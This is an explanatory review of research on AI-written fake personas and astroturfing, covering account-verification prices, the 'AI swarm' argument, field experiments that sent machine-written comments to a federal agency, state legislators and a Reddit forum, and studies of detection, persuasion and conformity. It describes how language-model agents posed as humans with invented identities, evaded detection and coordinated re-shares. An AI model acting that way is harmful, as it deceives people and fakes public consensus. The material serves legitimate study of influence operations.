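When someone opens a social media account, the platform commonly texts them a code to check that a real phone is involved. Vendors get around this check by keeping thousands of SIM cards, or renting virtual numbers, and selling the codes they receive. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

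The index's first published analysis covers the year to July 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the averages shown below next to the cost of text.

| Item | Price each | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-word letter from GPT-6 Luna | $0.00025 | $2.50 |
| A 300-word letter from GPT-6 Astra | $0.025 | $250 |
| A verification for Facebook, world average | $0.08 | $800 |
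| A verification for X or Instagram, world average | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| A verification in the United States, average platform | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| A verification for WhatsApp, world average | $1.02 | $10,200 |
| A verification in Japan, average platform | $4.93 | $49,300 |

One account can post many messages, so a fairer comparison is a persona that posts 100 times. By Musser's average, writing those posts by hand would have cost $44, or 550 times the price of a Facebook verification. With Luna they cost less than one cent, even with 500 tokens of instructions for every post, so buying the account is now the larger expense.

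These prices understate what a working network costs. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% with another. Physical SIM cards generally worked better than virtual numbers, which many platforms now recognise. A verified account is also new and has no followers, and the platform may delete it the next day.

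Fake accounts cost more where identity is harder to fake. They are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards there cost more and buyers have to show photo identification. Prices also rose in the month before 61 national elections, by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The researchers attribute this to influence operations needing local numbers, which is plausible, but the price data don't identify the buyers. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing its origin.

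None of these sums would deter a serious sponsor. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial", and the $4.2 million that Broadband for America spent would have bought more than 50 million Facebook verifications. Fake messages were already cheap. A 2022 study found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post, or roughly five cents each, including the account and delivery. That is much less than Musser's 44 cents for the writing alone, presumably because nobody wrote those comments with much care.

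### What cheap letters do to belief

Falling prices matter to the reader of the letters as well as to the sender. An example with invented numbers shows why.

A hypothetical official has to judge whether the public strongly supports a proposal. Before opening the mail, she puts the chance at 20%. In her experience, proposals with strong support bring a flood of letters 80% of the time. Other proposals bring one only 5% of the time, because faking a flood is expensive. A flood is therefore 16 times as likely with strong support as without it.

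Out of 100 such proposals, 20 have strong support, and 16 of those produce a flood. The other 80 produce 4 floods. Since 16 of the 20 floods reflect strong support, her belief should rise from 20% to 80% when a flood arrives.

Now suppose that fabrication becomes cheap and 60% of the 80 proposals without strong support also bring a flood. They produce 48 floods instead of 4, while the strongly supported proposals still produce 16. A flood is now only 4/3 times as likely with strong support as without it. Of the 64 floods, 16 reflect strong support, so seeing one should raise her belief from 20% to only 25%.

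An official who has not noticed the change will still be 80% confident when she should be only 25% confident, which benefits the fabricators. If she has noticed, genuine letter writers lose, because their letters take as much effort as before but now raise her confidence by five percentage points instead of sixty.

This result depends entirely on the jump from 5% to 60%, which is a made-up figure. Cheap text lets more sponsors fake a flood of letters, but they must also want to do so and be able to deliver the letters. If few sponsors meet both conditions, the ratio stays close to 16 and letters keep most of their value. A check that blocks letters sent under invented or stolen names would also restore much of the ratio, however cheap the text was.

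### The argument about AI swarms

A more ambitious argument holds that language models will change what an influence operation can do as well as what it costs. An AI swarm is a set of many personas run by language-model agents, programs that plan and act on their own, and it coordinates and adapts with little human direction. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that such swarms could fabricate a consensus that older networks of automated accounts could not. They describe their predictions of harm as "conditional claims". The argument has four main steps, and some have stronger evidence than others.

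Coordinated AI agents each keep a lasting identity and a memory of what they have said, and they pursue a common goal while varying their tone and wording. Researchers have already built systems that combine language models with memory, planning and communication between agents. They have also found a network of 1,140 accounts on X that held automated conversations using generative AI. Schroeder and his co-authors project that one adversary could run thousands of personas this way and let them divide the work among themselves, which is not a bold projection given current models.

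Next, the agents would infiltrate communities by mapping who talks to whom, picking out receptive groups and joining them using the local slang and concerns. Software can already map a network, and language models can imitate a community's style. Winning a real community's trust and keeping it for months is harder, and the article cites no documented case of a swarm doing so.

The swarm would then adapt. Agents would post many versions of a message, see which did best, and spread those, perhaps running millions of small tests at once. Advertisers have long tested messages this way, so the principle is sound, but the scale is speculative. The article says only that swarms "may" reach it given enough feedback. That much feedback requires a great many readers, and an account that nobody follows gets hardly any readers. A swarm writing to a regulator would get no feedback until the decision came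 out.

The last step is apparent consensus. People who see the same view from many seemingly independent accounts, in communities that usually disagree, would take it for the majority view and shift towards it. Networks of simple automated accounts have already faked popularity by repeating messages. Schroeder and his co-authors expect swarms to do it more convincingly because their accounts would sound different from one another. They have no measurement of a swarm changing opinion this way, so the step on which the threat to democracy depends is also a projection.

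### The argument that text was never the bottleneck

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that cheaper text should make little difference. Misinformation was already abundant and mostly free, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small group of very active users consumes most of it. They seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans, and they have no trouble finding enough. Because people's attention is limited, more false articles would mostly compete with existing ones for the same few readers.

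Better writing would make little difference, in their view, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the misinformation. Language models can also help reliable outlets improve their work. Since misinformation is so rare by comparison, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more overall. The sender of a personalised message still has to get it to the right person, and the cost of reaching people "remains a bottleneck".

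Both sides can cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and his co-authors take this as a sign of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the agency had plenty of text, and most Twitter users hardly saw it, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would predict. Better personas might have attracted more followers, but the 2016 figures don't show that they would have.

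In a footnote, the sceptics considered whether chatbots might befriend people on social media and later feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". The swarm argument builds on this possibility. If agents can build an audience by talking to people one at a time, then language models do reduce the cost of distribution, and distribution becomes less of a bottleneck. Nobody could do this well at scale in 2023. It is much more realistic with current models, although agents still have to find people who want to talk to them.

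After the 2024 elections, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the large effects predicted had not happened and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more. This supports the sceptics, but only for the models of 2024, which were much worse than later ones at working unsupervised. Simon, Altay and Mercier had also warned that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

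Their argument is weaker for letters and comments than for social media. Readers can scroll past a post, but American agencies have to consider the comments they receive and congressional offices record their mail, so a fabricator who writes to them doesn't need to attract an audience. Text for these campaigns was already cheap in 2017, but the templates left a pattern that Kao could find. For $2.50, a sponsor can now generate 10,000 letters that make different arguments in different styles, leaving much less of a pattern for his method to detect.

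## Field experiments: machine-written messages sent to officials and forums

Machine-written messages help a fabricator only if recipients accept them. Researchers have tested whether they do three times, on recipients who did not know about the experiment: a federal agency in 2019, state legislators in 2020, and members of a debating forum on Reddit in 2024 and 2025. Current language models are far better than those used in all three experiments, so the mistakes that gave some messages away are a poor guide to what a recipient would notice now. The model's age matters much less where a message got through because nobody checked who had sent it.

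### A thousand comments on Medicaid in Idaho

In the summer of 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, was doing advocacy work on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. His group spent a lot of time collecting good comments from the public, and he realised that a program could write them, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)*. That autumn he tried it on Idaho's request for a federal waiver to impose work requirements on Medicaid recipients, which the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services had opened to public comment for a month. Comments on such waivers can matter, since courts had already blocked similar plans in three states, partly because officials had not properly considered objections.

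Weiss generated the text with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. As he explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, he first downloaded 18,896 comments on similar waivers in 17 other states. He removed duplicates and stock phrases from campaign letters, and changed the names of states, cities and governors to Idaho's. He then trained GPT-2 further on these comments so that it picked up their subject and tone. The model produced 179,034 different comments.

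Weiss read 2,082 of the generated comments and kept 1,001 (48%) that were coherent and relevant. That rate is nearly twice Musser's average break-even point, so even this very weak model would probably have saved money.

More of the comments opposed the waiver than supported it, because the same was true of the comments GPT-2 had learned from. Some described the experiences of invented people, such as a diabetic whose daughter had high blood pressure and someone who had been a social worker in Idaho for over 35 years. The comments carried no false names, because Weiss's program filled in only a text box.

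The program ran on an old laptop for four days. The site had no CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and it did not ask commenters to confirm an email address or phone number. It accepted 897 comments from a single internet address at Harvard before it stopped loading. Weiss could not tell whether the agency or a contractor had blocked him. He recorded the error "address in use", which the Chrome browser normally displays for a fault on the user's own computer, so he may not have been blocked at all. The site accepted the other 104 comments, which he sent through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.

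His comments made up 55% of the 1,810 that the agency received. The share was so high largely because he chose a quiet proceeding, in which everyone else sent only 809. The same 1,001 comments would have been about 2% of those on the 401(k) rule. However, Weiss put the cost at under $100 and had another 177,000 or so comments that he had not read.

He also tested whether people could tell the program's comments from the others. He recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and first gave them six easy examples, including three chosen because they were obviously incoherent or off the subject. Of the 198 people who finished, 108 got at least five of the six right, and he counted only their results. Each of them judged 20 comments from a pool of 100, half written by the program and half by other commenters. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as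 chance.

Participants strongly tended to assume that comments were human, which the average does not show. They correctly identified 67% of the human comments but only 31% of the machine ones, so they judged 69% of the machine comments to be human, slightly more than the share for real human comments. Some real comments looked suspicious because their writers had left in the words "Insert Comment Here" from a campaign's form.

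Agency staff might have been better at spotting machine-written comments than the participants, who spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each one. Nearly half of the participants who finished had failed the easy examples. About twenty people saw a comment by a supposed physician warning that the waiver would make "our state so sickly", and none of them identified it as machine-written. Staff who work on Medicaid might have found that wording suspicious. They would also have seen the comments together, which makes repetition easier to notice. But they would have had far more than 20 comments to read, and no warning that any were fake.

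To limit the harm, Weiss stopped at about a thousand comments and put an identifying tag on each. On the first working day after the comment period closed, he sent the agency a list of them and withdrew them all with its cooperation. Until then, the public file contained more fake comments than real ones. His paper does not mention review by an ethics board. Latanya Sweeney, the Harvard professor who edits the journal that published it, told the Harvard Gazette that several groups in the federal government were making changes as a result of his work.

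### Thirty-two thousand emails to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, the political scientists behind the "Rebecca Johnson" email, ran a larger experiment on six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Cornell students wrote a left-wing and a right-wing letter on each issue. Given these 12 letters as examples, GPT-3, OpenAI's best model in 2020, wrote 100 new letters for every combination of issue and side, according to Blackwood's *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (2023).

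A program then sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3. Erickson's newspaper column *There Probably Needs to Be a Law* (2023) puts the number of recipients at 7,132 state legislators, but wrongly describes all the messages as machine-written. Each legislator received four or five emails. Kreps and Kriner made the senders' names by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023).

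Kreps and Kriner could not directly observe how credible legislators found the letters, so they counted replies. They borrowed the method from studies of discrimination, in which researchers email legislators under, for example, Hispanic or Muslim names and see whether some names get fewer answers. They reasoned in their Brookings summary that a busy legislator would not bother to answer a message that was plainly robotic or nonsensical. If machine-written letters got as many replies as human ones, legislators presumably found them about as credible.

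Legislators answered 17.3% of the students' emails and nearly as many of GPT-3's, 15.4%. If each group made up half of the emails sent, that is roughly 2,800 replies against 2,500. The gap of about two percentage points is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

Legislators replied to GPT-3's letters and the students' letters at practically the same rate on gun control and health care. GPT-3's reply rate was slightly higher on education, but the difference could easily be chance. Legislators answered fewer of its letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, though the gap on these issues was only about four percentage points. Kreps and Kriner concluded that GPT-3's letters on the first three issues were almost indistinguishable from human ones to legislative offices.

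The replies do not fully support that conclusion. An office may acknowledge everything it receives, and an automatic acknowledgement is not evidence that anybody believed the letter. Such replies would also make the gap in reply rates between student and machine letters look smaller than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that ten in every 100 emails brought an automatic reply regardless of who wrote them. Considered replies would then number 7.3 per 100 student letters and 5.4 per 100 machine letters. Staff who read the letters would be answering machine letters about a quarter less often than student letters, whereas the raw reply rate is only about a ninth lower.

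A legislator can send a personal reply while doubting who the sender is. The one who heard from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father, wrote back to ask whether Rebecca was really the sender's name, agreed about guns and asked to meet. In the data, this reply counts as a success for GPT-3. Another legislator's reply to "Margaret", who claimed to be 15 and to have a friend who had had an abortion, is better evidence that the recipient believed the message. It greeted her personally and thanked her for supporting legislation on reproductive health care.

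Reply rates can also understate the letters' influence. More than four-fifths of the letters in each group got no answer, but offices may still have recorded some of them as constituent opinion.

The students were not constituents of the legislators they wrote to, so the "human" letters were also fabricated. The experiment therefore compared two sets of letters from false constituents and found that the wording made little difference. It included no letters from real voters, so it could not show whether offices treated false constituents differently from genuine ones.

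Kreps and Kriner later told some of the legislators about the experiment and asked how they recognised fakes. Several said the letters lacked local details. Others represented districts so small that they could recognise a fake by an unfamiliar name. Some letters were bland or repetitive, and GPT-3 had trouble keeping to a consistent political position, especially in right-wing letters about guns. These accounts probably make the legislators look more alert than they were, because it is easy to remember being suspicious after learning of a trick.

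Most of these clues would help less today. Checking the sender's name can still expose a fake, however well the message is written, but only if the name is invented. John Kaehny, who runs the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, pointed out to Gothamist that a malicious sender could take real names from a voter or marketing database. The firms that faked comments on net neutrality had already done much the same.

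Because the study relied on deception, Cornell gave the design an extra ethics review. The staff who handled the emails had not agreed to take part. If they spent two minutes on each email, the experiment took up about 1,080 hours of their time during the first year of the pandemic.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards it a "delta", which gives researchers a public record of who persuaded whom. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post comments written by language models there, without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit.

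The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The archive the moderators later released contains 1,532. In many of the comments, the accounts adopted personas. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and others posed as a trauma counsellor, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter and a patient who had been treated badly at a foreign hospital.

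In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label every comment in the archive and checked a sample of the labels. In 43% of the comments, the supposed writer claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a personal experience. About 46% referred to the opponent's identity.

The researchers, who never gave their names publicly, described the design in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose among them, and a researcher read the winner before it went up. The draft gives these results:

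| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, after training on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Other users' direct replies to posts | 3% | 2–3% |

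Personalisation was the most intrusive part of the experiment, since a model read up to 100 of each poster's earlier contributions to make guesses about the poster. It improved the result by one percentage point, which is well within the margin of error.

The experiment could not establish the draft's main claim, that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people, because the researchers randomised posts among three kinds of machine comment and never included a human one. They compared the machine comments with whatever other users happened to write. A user may write one line in a hurry, while each machine comment was the best of 16 attempts. The draft reports that allowing for how quickly a comment appeared made no difference, but the team would have needed people to reply to a random share of the same posts with similar care to isolate the effect of the machine.

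Another problem is that the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted. This cut the sample from 1,061 posts, by the draft's count, to 478. Across all 1,783 comments, The Decoder's total of 137 deltas gives a rate of just under 8%, about half the average of the three rates in the table. That is still well above the human baseline of 3%, but the researchers do not state in the draft whether the baseline also excludes deleted posts, so the size of the real gap is unclear.

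It is also unclear who awarded the deltas. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, object that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls. They suggest that some models may have been persuading other models, but offer no evidence that this happened often. Even a delta from a real person shows only that someone who had asked for counter-arguments publicly acknowledged a good one, and it may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

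The experiment's most serious gap for research on fabricated opinion is that it did not compare comments that used a false identity with comments that did not. Its results therefore cannot show whether posing as a rape survivor or a counsellor made an argument more persuasive.

The researchers reported that no user suspected the comments were machine-written, which they took as a sign that networks of such accounts could blend into a community. But Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, leaving the 13 that the moderators listed as still active. Reddit has not explained how it identified the 21, and it may have been by their behaviour rather than their writing.

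### The complaint and the withdrawal

The project had gone to a university ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, the only one with AI bots, according to Swissinfo. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. In their instructions to the model that profiled users, the researchers also falsely stated that those users had given informed consent.

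The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. The moderators filed a complaint and then told their users on 26 April, in a post archived by the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025). One of their objections was that the team had switched from arguments based on values, which the committee had reviewed, to personalised ones without seeking new approval. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

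Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. They apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that the subject was important and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. People do argue differently when they know they are talking to a machine. But the researchers could have asked the moderators privately, without alerting individual users, and should have done so even if they expected a refusal. The moderators say they would have refused. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded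 copy of the forum, without deceiving its members. Such a study can't observe a live argument, but the Zurich researchers couldn't answer their own main question either, because their design lacked a proper human comparison.

### From acceptance to influence

Later trials, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), randomly assigned consenting participants to a human or an AI persuader, a comparison missing from the Zurich experiment. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, outline a follow-up to Kreps and Kriner's work on how generative AI changes political attitudes and behaviour more broadly, including what happens once people know that a message may be machine-written.

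*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines a petition website that gave its users an AI writing tool. Paid raters judged a sample of 417 petitions, about half of them from before the tool arrived. The later petitions were better written and more persuasive on average, but their outcomes did not improve. The petitioners were real people, so the study is about AI assistance rather than fabrication, but it suggests that more persuasive text does not necessarily get better results.

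None of the three field experiments measured whether the messages affected a decision. Weiss withdrew his comments before the agency could consider them, Kreps and Kriner counted replies rather than votes, and a delta on Reddit marks a change of view without committing the user to act on it. The researchers also sent the messages themselves, for their own research, so the experiments don't show how often anyone else does this. They did show that a federal comment site would accept a thousand machine-written comments from one laptop, that legislators would write back to constituents who did not exist, and that forum users would argue for months with invented people without voicing suspicion.

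## Laboratory and survey experiments: recognition, persuasion and apparent majorities

Survey and laboratory experiments let researchers randomly assign what people read and question them afterwards. Researchers can then measure what readers notice and how far their opinions move, which field experiments are poorly suited to doing. They have tested whether people recognise machine-written text, whether it persuades them, and whether they move towards what appears to be the majority view.

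### Can readers recognise machine-written text?

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) tested 697 people on a set of 220 tweets about subjects such as vaccines and climate change, half written by Twitter users and half by GPT-3. Participants identified the source correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. Like the readers in the Medicaid test, they tended to assume a human author, so they recognised 63% of the human tweets but only 37% of GPT-3's. Their confidence in their ability to tell the two apart fell from about 2.7 to 1.7 out of five, even before they saw their scores.

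Ordinary readers find text from newer models no easier to recognise. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) compared news texts by people with texts from six language models. Participants' average ratings of the two differed by 0.04 standard deviations, a negligible difference, and texts from small open models were as hard to recognise as those from GPT-4o. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but declined after about 30, as participants increasingly answered "fake". This decline is a concern for officials who have thousands of comments to read.

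In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67% of human posts and 43% of posts that a model had altered. The second figure is below 50% only because "don't know" counted as a miss; participants called the altered posts AI 276 times and human 275 times. Recognising an altered post would show only that a person had used an editing tool.

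People who often use language models for writing are far better at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge whether articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or a machine. Each machine-written article had the same title as a human one. The four readers who seldom or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The five who often used them for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

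The expert readers looked for words that models overuse, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. One of them relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer and caught only 17% of the articles from o1-Pro, then a new OpenAI model. The researchers make no claim about social media posts, which are shorter and offer fewer clues. They paid readers $2 per article, including a written explanation. At that rate, having five experts read 10,000 letters would cost $100,000, while a sponsor can generate the letters for $2.50.

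A conversation gives people more evidence, since they can ask questions. In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had given it a persona, and much less often when they had not.

Those games lasted five minutes. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) suspected that the time limit had helped the machine, so for *A Rigorous Turing Test* they ran 37 games without one. GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one judge, but it is an older model than GPT-4.5, so its failure can't be attributed to the extra time alone. In a 15-minute version of the San Diego test, which Temtsin and colleagues also describe, judges correctly identified GPT-5 in 41% of games, still worse than guessing.

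In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put AI agents into small teams that worked together by text chat. Unlike judges in a Turing test, the 786 participants were not told that machines were present. When asked afterwards which teammates were human, they did no better than chance. A program given the same conversations could separate people from machines very accurately, so the conversations contained usable clues. Participants had instead relied on cues such as how fast or fluently a teammate wrote, which had little to do with who was human.

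Readers are somewhat better at recognizing generated text when they see a whole discussion. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people trying to tell real Reddit discussions from generated ones were wrong 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some noticed that the AI users agreed with one another too much.

In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of participants in discussions without any AI believed that one of the others was an AI. If constituents and commenters face the same suspicion, some officials will discount letters that people wrote themselves.

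### Does machine-written propaganda persuade?

Josh Goldstein, who led the 2023 forecast about influence operations, also tested whether a model could match real propagandists. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two topics and, for comparison, gave opinions on the other four without reading anything.

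Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's main point, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and excluding them raised its figure to 45.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the result for the real propaganda. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a clear statement of the point and better-written examples, and counted only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure overstates what a propagandist could expect, because the researchers chose the best articles after seeing the results, and a propagandist would have to choose beforehand.

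The main points were claims that most Americans had probably not thought about, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Someone who reads such a claim in an article may agree with it simply because they know nothing else about the subject. An article about abortion or taxes would surely persuade fewer people.

More recent experiments use conversations about familiar political issues instead of articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved ratings by about 7 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 10.5.

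The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, consistent with the small difference in the Reddit experiment. A model ten times as large was about 1.6 points more persuasive.

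Special training mattered more, at least for small models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which of a dozen or more replies from a model would be most persuasive, and sent only that reply. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o on its own. The small model still relied on a leading company's model to choose its replies, so the result doesn't show that a sponsor could manage without one. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

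Several of the same researchers then compared AI with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

The table shows these results alongside those from the 2021 survey. The figures for articles count people who agreed, while those for conversations are average changes on the 100-point scale, so the two are not directly comparable.

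| What participants did | Compared with | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read real covert propaganda | Reading nothing on the topic | 23 points more people agreed | No follow-up |
| Read a GPT-3 article | Reading nothing on the topic | 19 points more people agreed | No follow-up |
| Talked to GPT-4o (2025 study) | No persuasive conversation | About 10 points | About 4 points after a month |
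| Talked to an AI (2026 study) | A chat about something neutral | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Talked to a human persuader (2026 study) | A chat about something neutral | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months, too small to distinguish from zero |

The 2026 study's most useful result for anyone running fake accounts is that the AI lost its lead over debaters who had been coached against it when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12.

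A sockpuppet faces much the same limits, because nobody believes that an ordinary commenter can type 294 words in a second. Posing as a person would therefore make the model about four points less persuasive. It would still argue as well as a coached champion debater, in as many conversations at once as the operator could start.

Disguising machine-generated text as human writing doesn't seem to make its argument stronger either. The 2026 paper cites evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't reduce its persuasive effect. A sponsor who only wants to win arguments could use an openly labelled chatbot, if people were willing to talk to it, but a single chatbot can't make an opinion look popular.

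### Do people move towards an apparent majority?

Widespread agreement can give a reader reason to change her mind even if nobody offers an argument, because it is evidence that others have found good reasons for their view. Suppose she has no view on a yes-or-no question and thinks each commenter has a 60% chance of being right. One comment saying yes should make her 60% confident. Each independent comment saying yes multiplies the odds by 1.5, so five should bring them to about 7.6 to 1, or 88% confidence. If one operator wrote all five, she has only one person's opinion and should still be 60% confident.

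Schroeder and colleagues base much of their warning about AI swarms on this loss of independence. Fake comments could produce what psychologists call informational conformity, where people treat a majority as evidence, or normative conformity, where they go along with the majority to fit in.

In Solomon Asch's classic experiments from the 1950s, students had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after a group of his confederates had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. The students went along with the group about 37% of the time, while people judging alone hardly ever made a mistake. But the students were in a room with the majority, whereas someone scrolling through comments can disagree without anyone noticing.

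Fake upvotes also influence readers. In a study published in *Science* in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly added one upvote or downvote to some of 101,281 comments on a social news site. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote a comment with a fake upvote than one without, and these comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. Other users corrected the fake downvotes. The evidence is strong because people were using the site as usual, but rating a comment is a smaller step than changing a political opinion.

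In experiments on astroturfing, Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl showed readers fake comments on subjects such as Russian interference in the 2016 American election. A few comments were enough to bias readers' impressions of public opinion, according to the University of Passau's *New article published*. Warning readers beforehand helped only if the warning rebutted the arguments the comments made, and even this protection wore off.

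A reader can misjudge public opinion without changing her own, so the effect on personal opinions needs a separate test. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments of this kind and measured their opinions and how certain they were. The comments could shift opinions and made people less sure of them. However, each comment also contained an argument, so the effect of the arguments is difficult to separate from the effect of how many people seemed to agree.

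Results with machine majorities are mixed. One repetition of Asch's experiment that used robots found no significant conformity and another found some, according to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). In a third, children went along with the robots while adults tended to resist. Groups of language-model personas seem to have more influence when they share the participant's identity. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) cites experiments in which such groups increased donations or changed how people treated evidence on social issues.

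In the robot experiments, people could see that the majority was not human. Sponsors of fake accounts hide this, so weak conformity to visible robots gives little reason to think people would resist fake accounts. Zerback's experiments are a better guide because they show how people respond to majorities they believe to be human.

Bots can also change whom people listen to. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70% of participants who had a bot in their experimental network followed it at least once. They also tended to follow other people whose views were close to the bot's. This bot gave accurate information, but a dishonest one might gain followers the same way, and real people would then repeat its position.

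Conformity seems to fade quickly. In a 2014 experiment by Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu, people rated how attractive faces were, learned how a group had rated them, and later rated them again. Their ratings still leaned towards the group's up to three days later, but not after a week. The effect may differ for political opinions, which matter more to people than faces do, and a campaign might renew it by posting every day. Even a three-day effect may be long enough to matter just before a vote.

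### Simulated campaigns and simulated audiences

Ethics boards are unlikely to let researchers release a swarm of AI agents on a real electorate, so some researchers have used simulations instead. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small social network of 50 language-model agents. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles taken from real Twitter accounts, and half of them leaned towards the candidate's side.

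In one version the operators knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. Each version ran three times for 50 rounds. Operators who knew only their goal already directed 82% of their re-shares to one another's posts. This rose to 96% when they knew their teammates and was little different, at 94%, when they held meetings. Re-shares by ordinary users rose from 0.75 per operator post in the first version to 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third, while the number of comments hardly changed.

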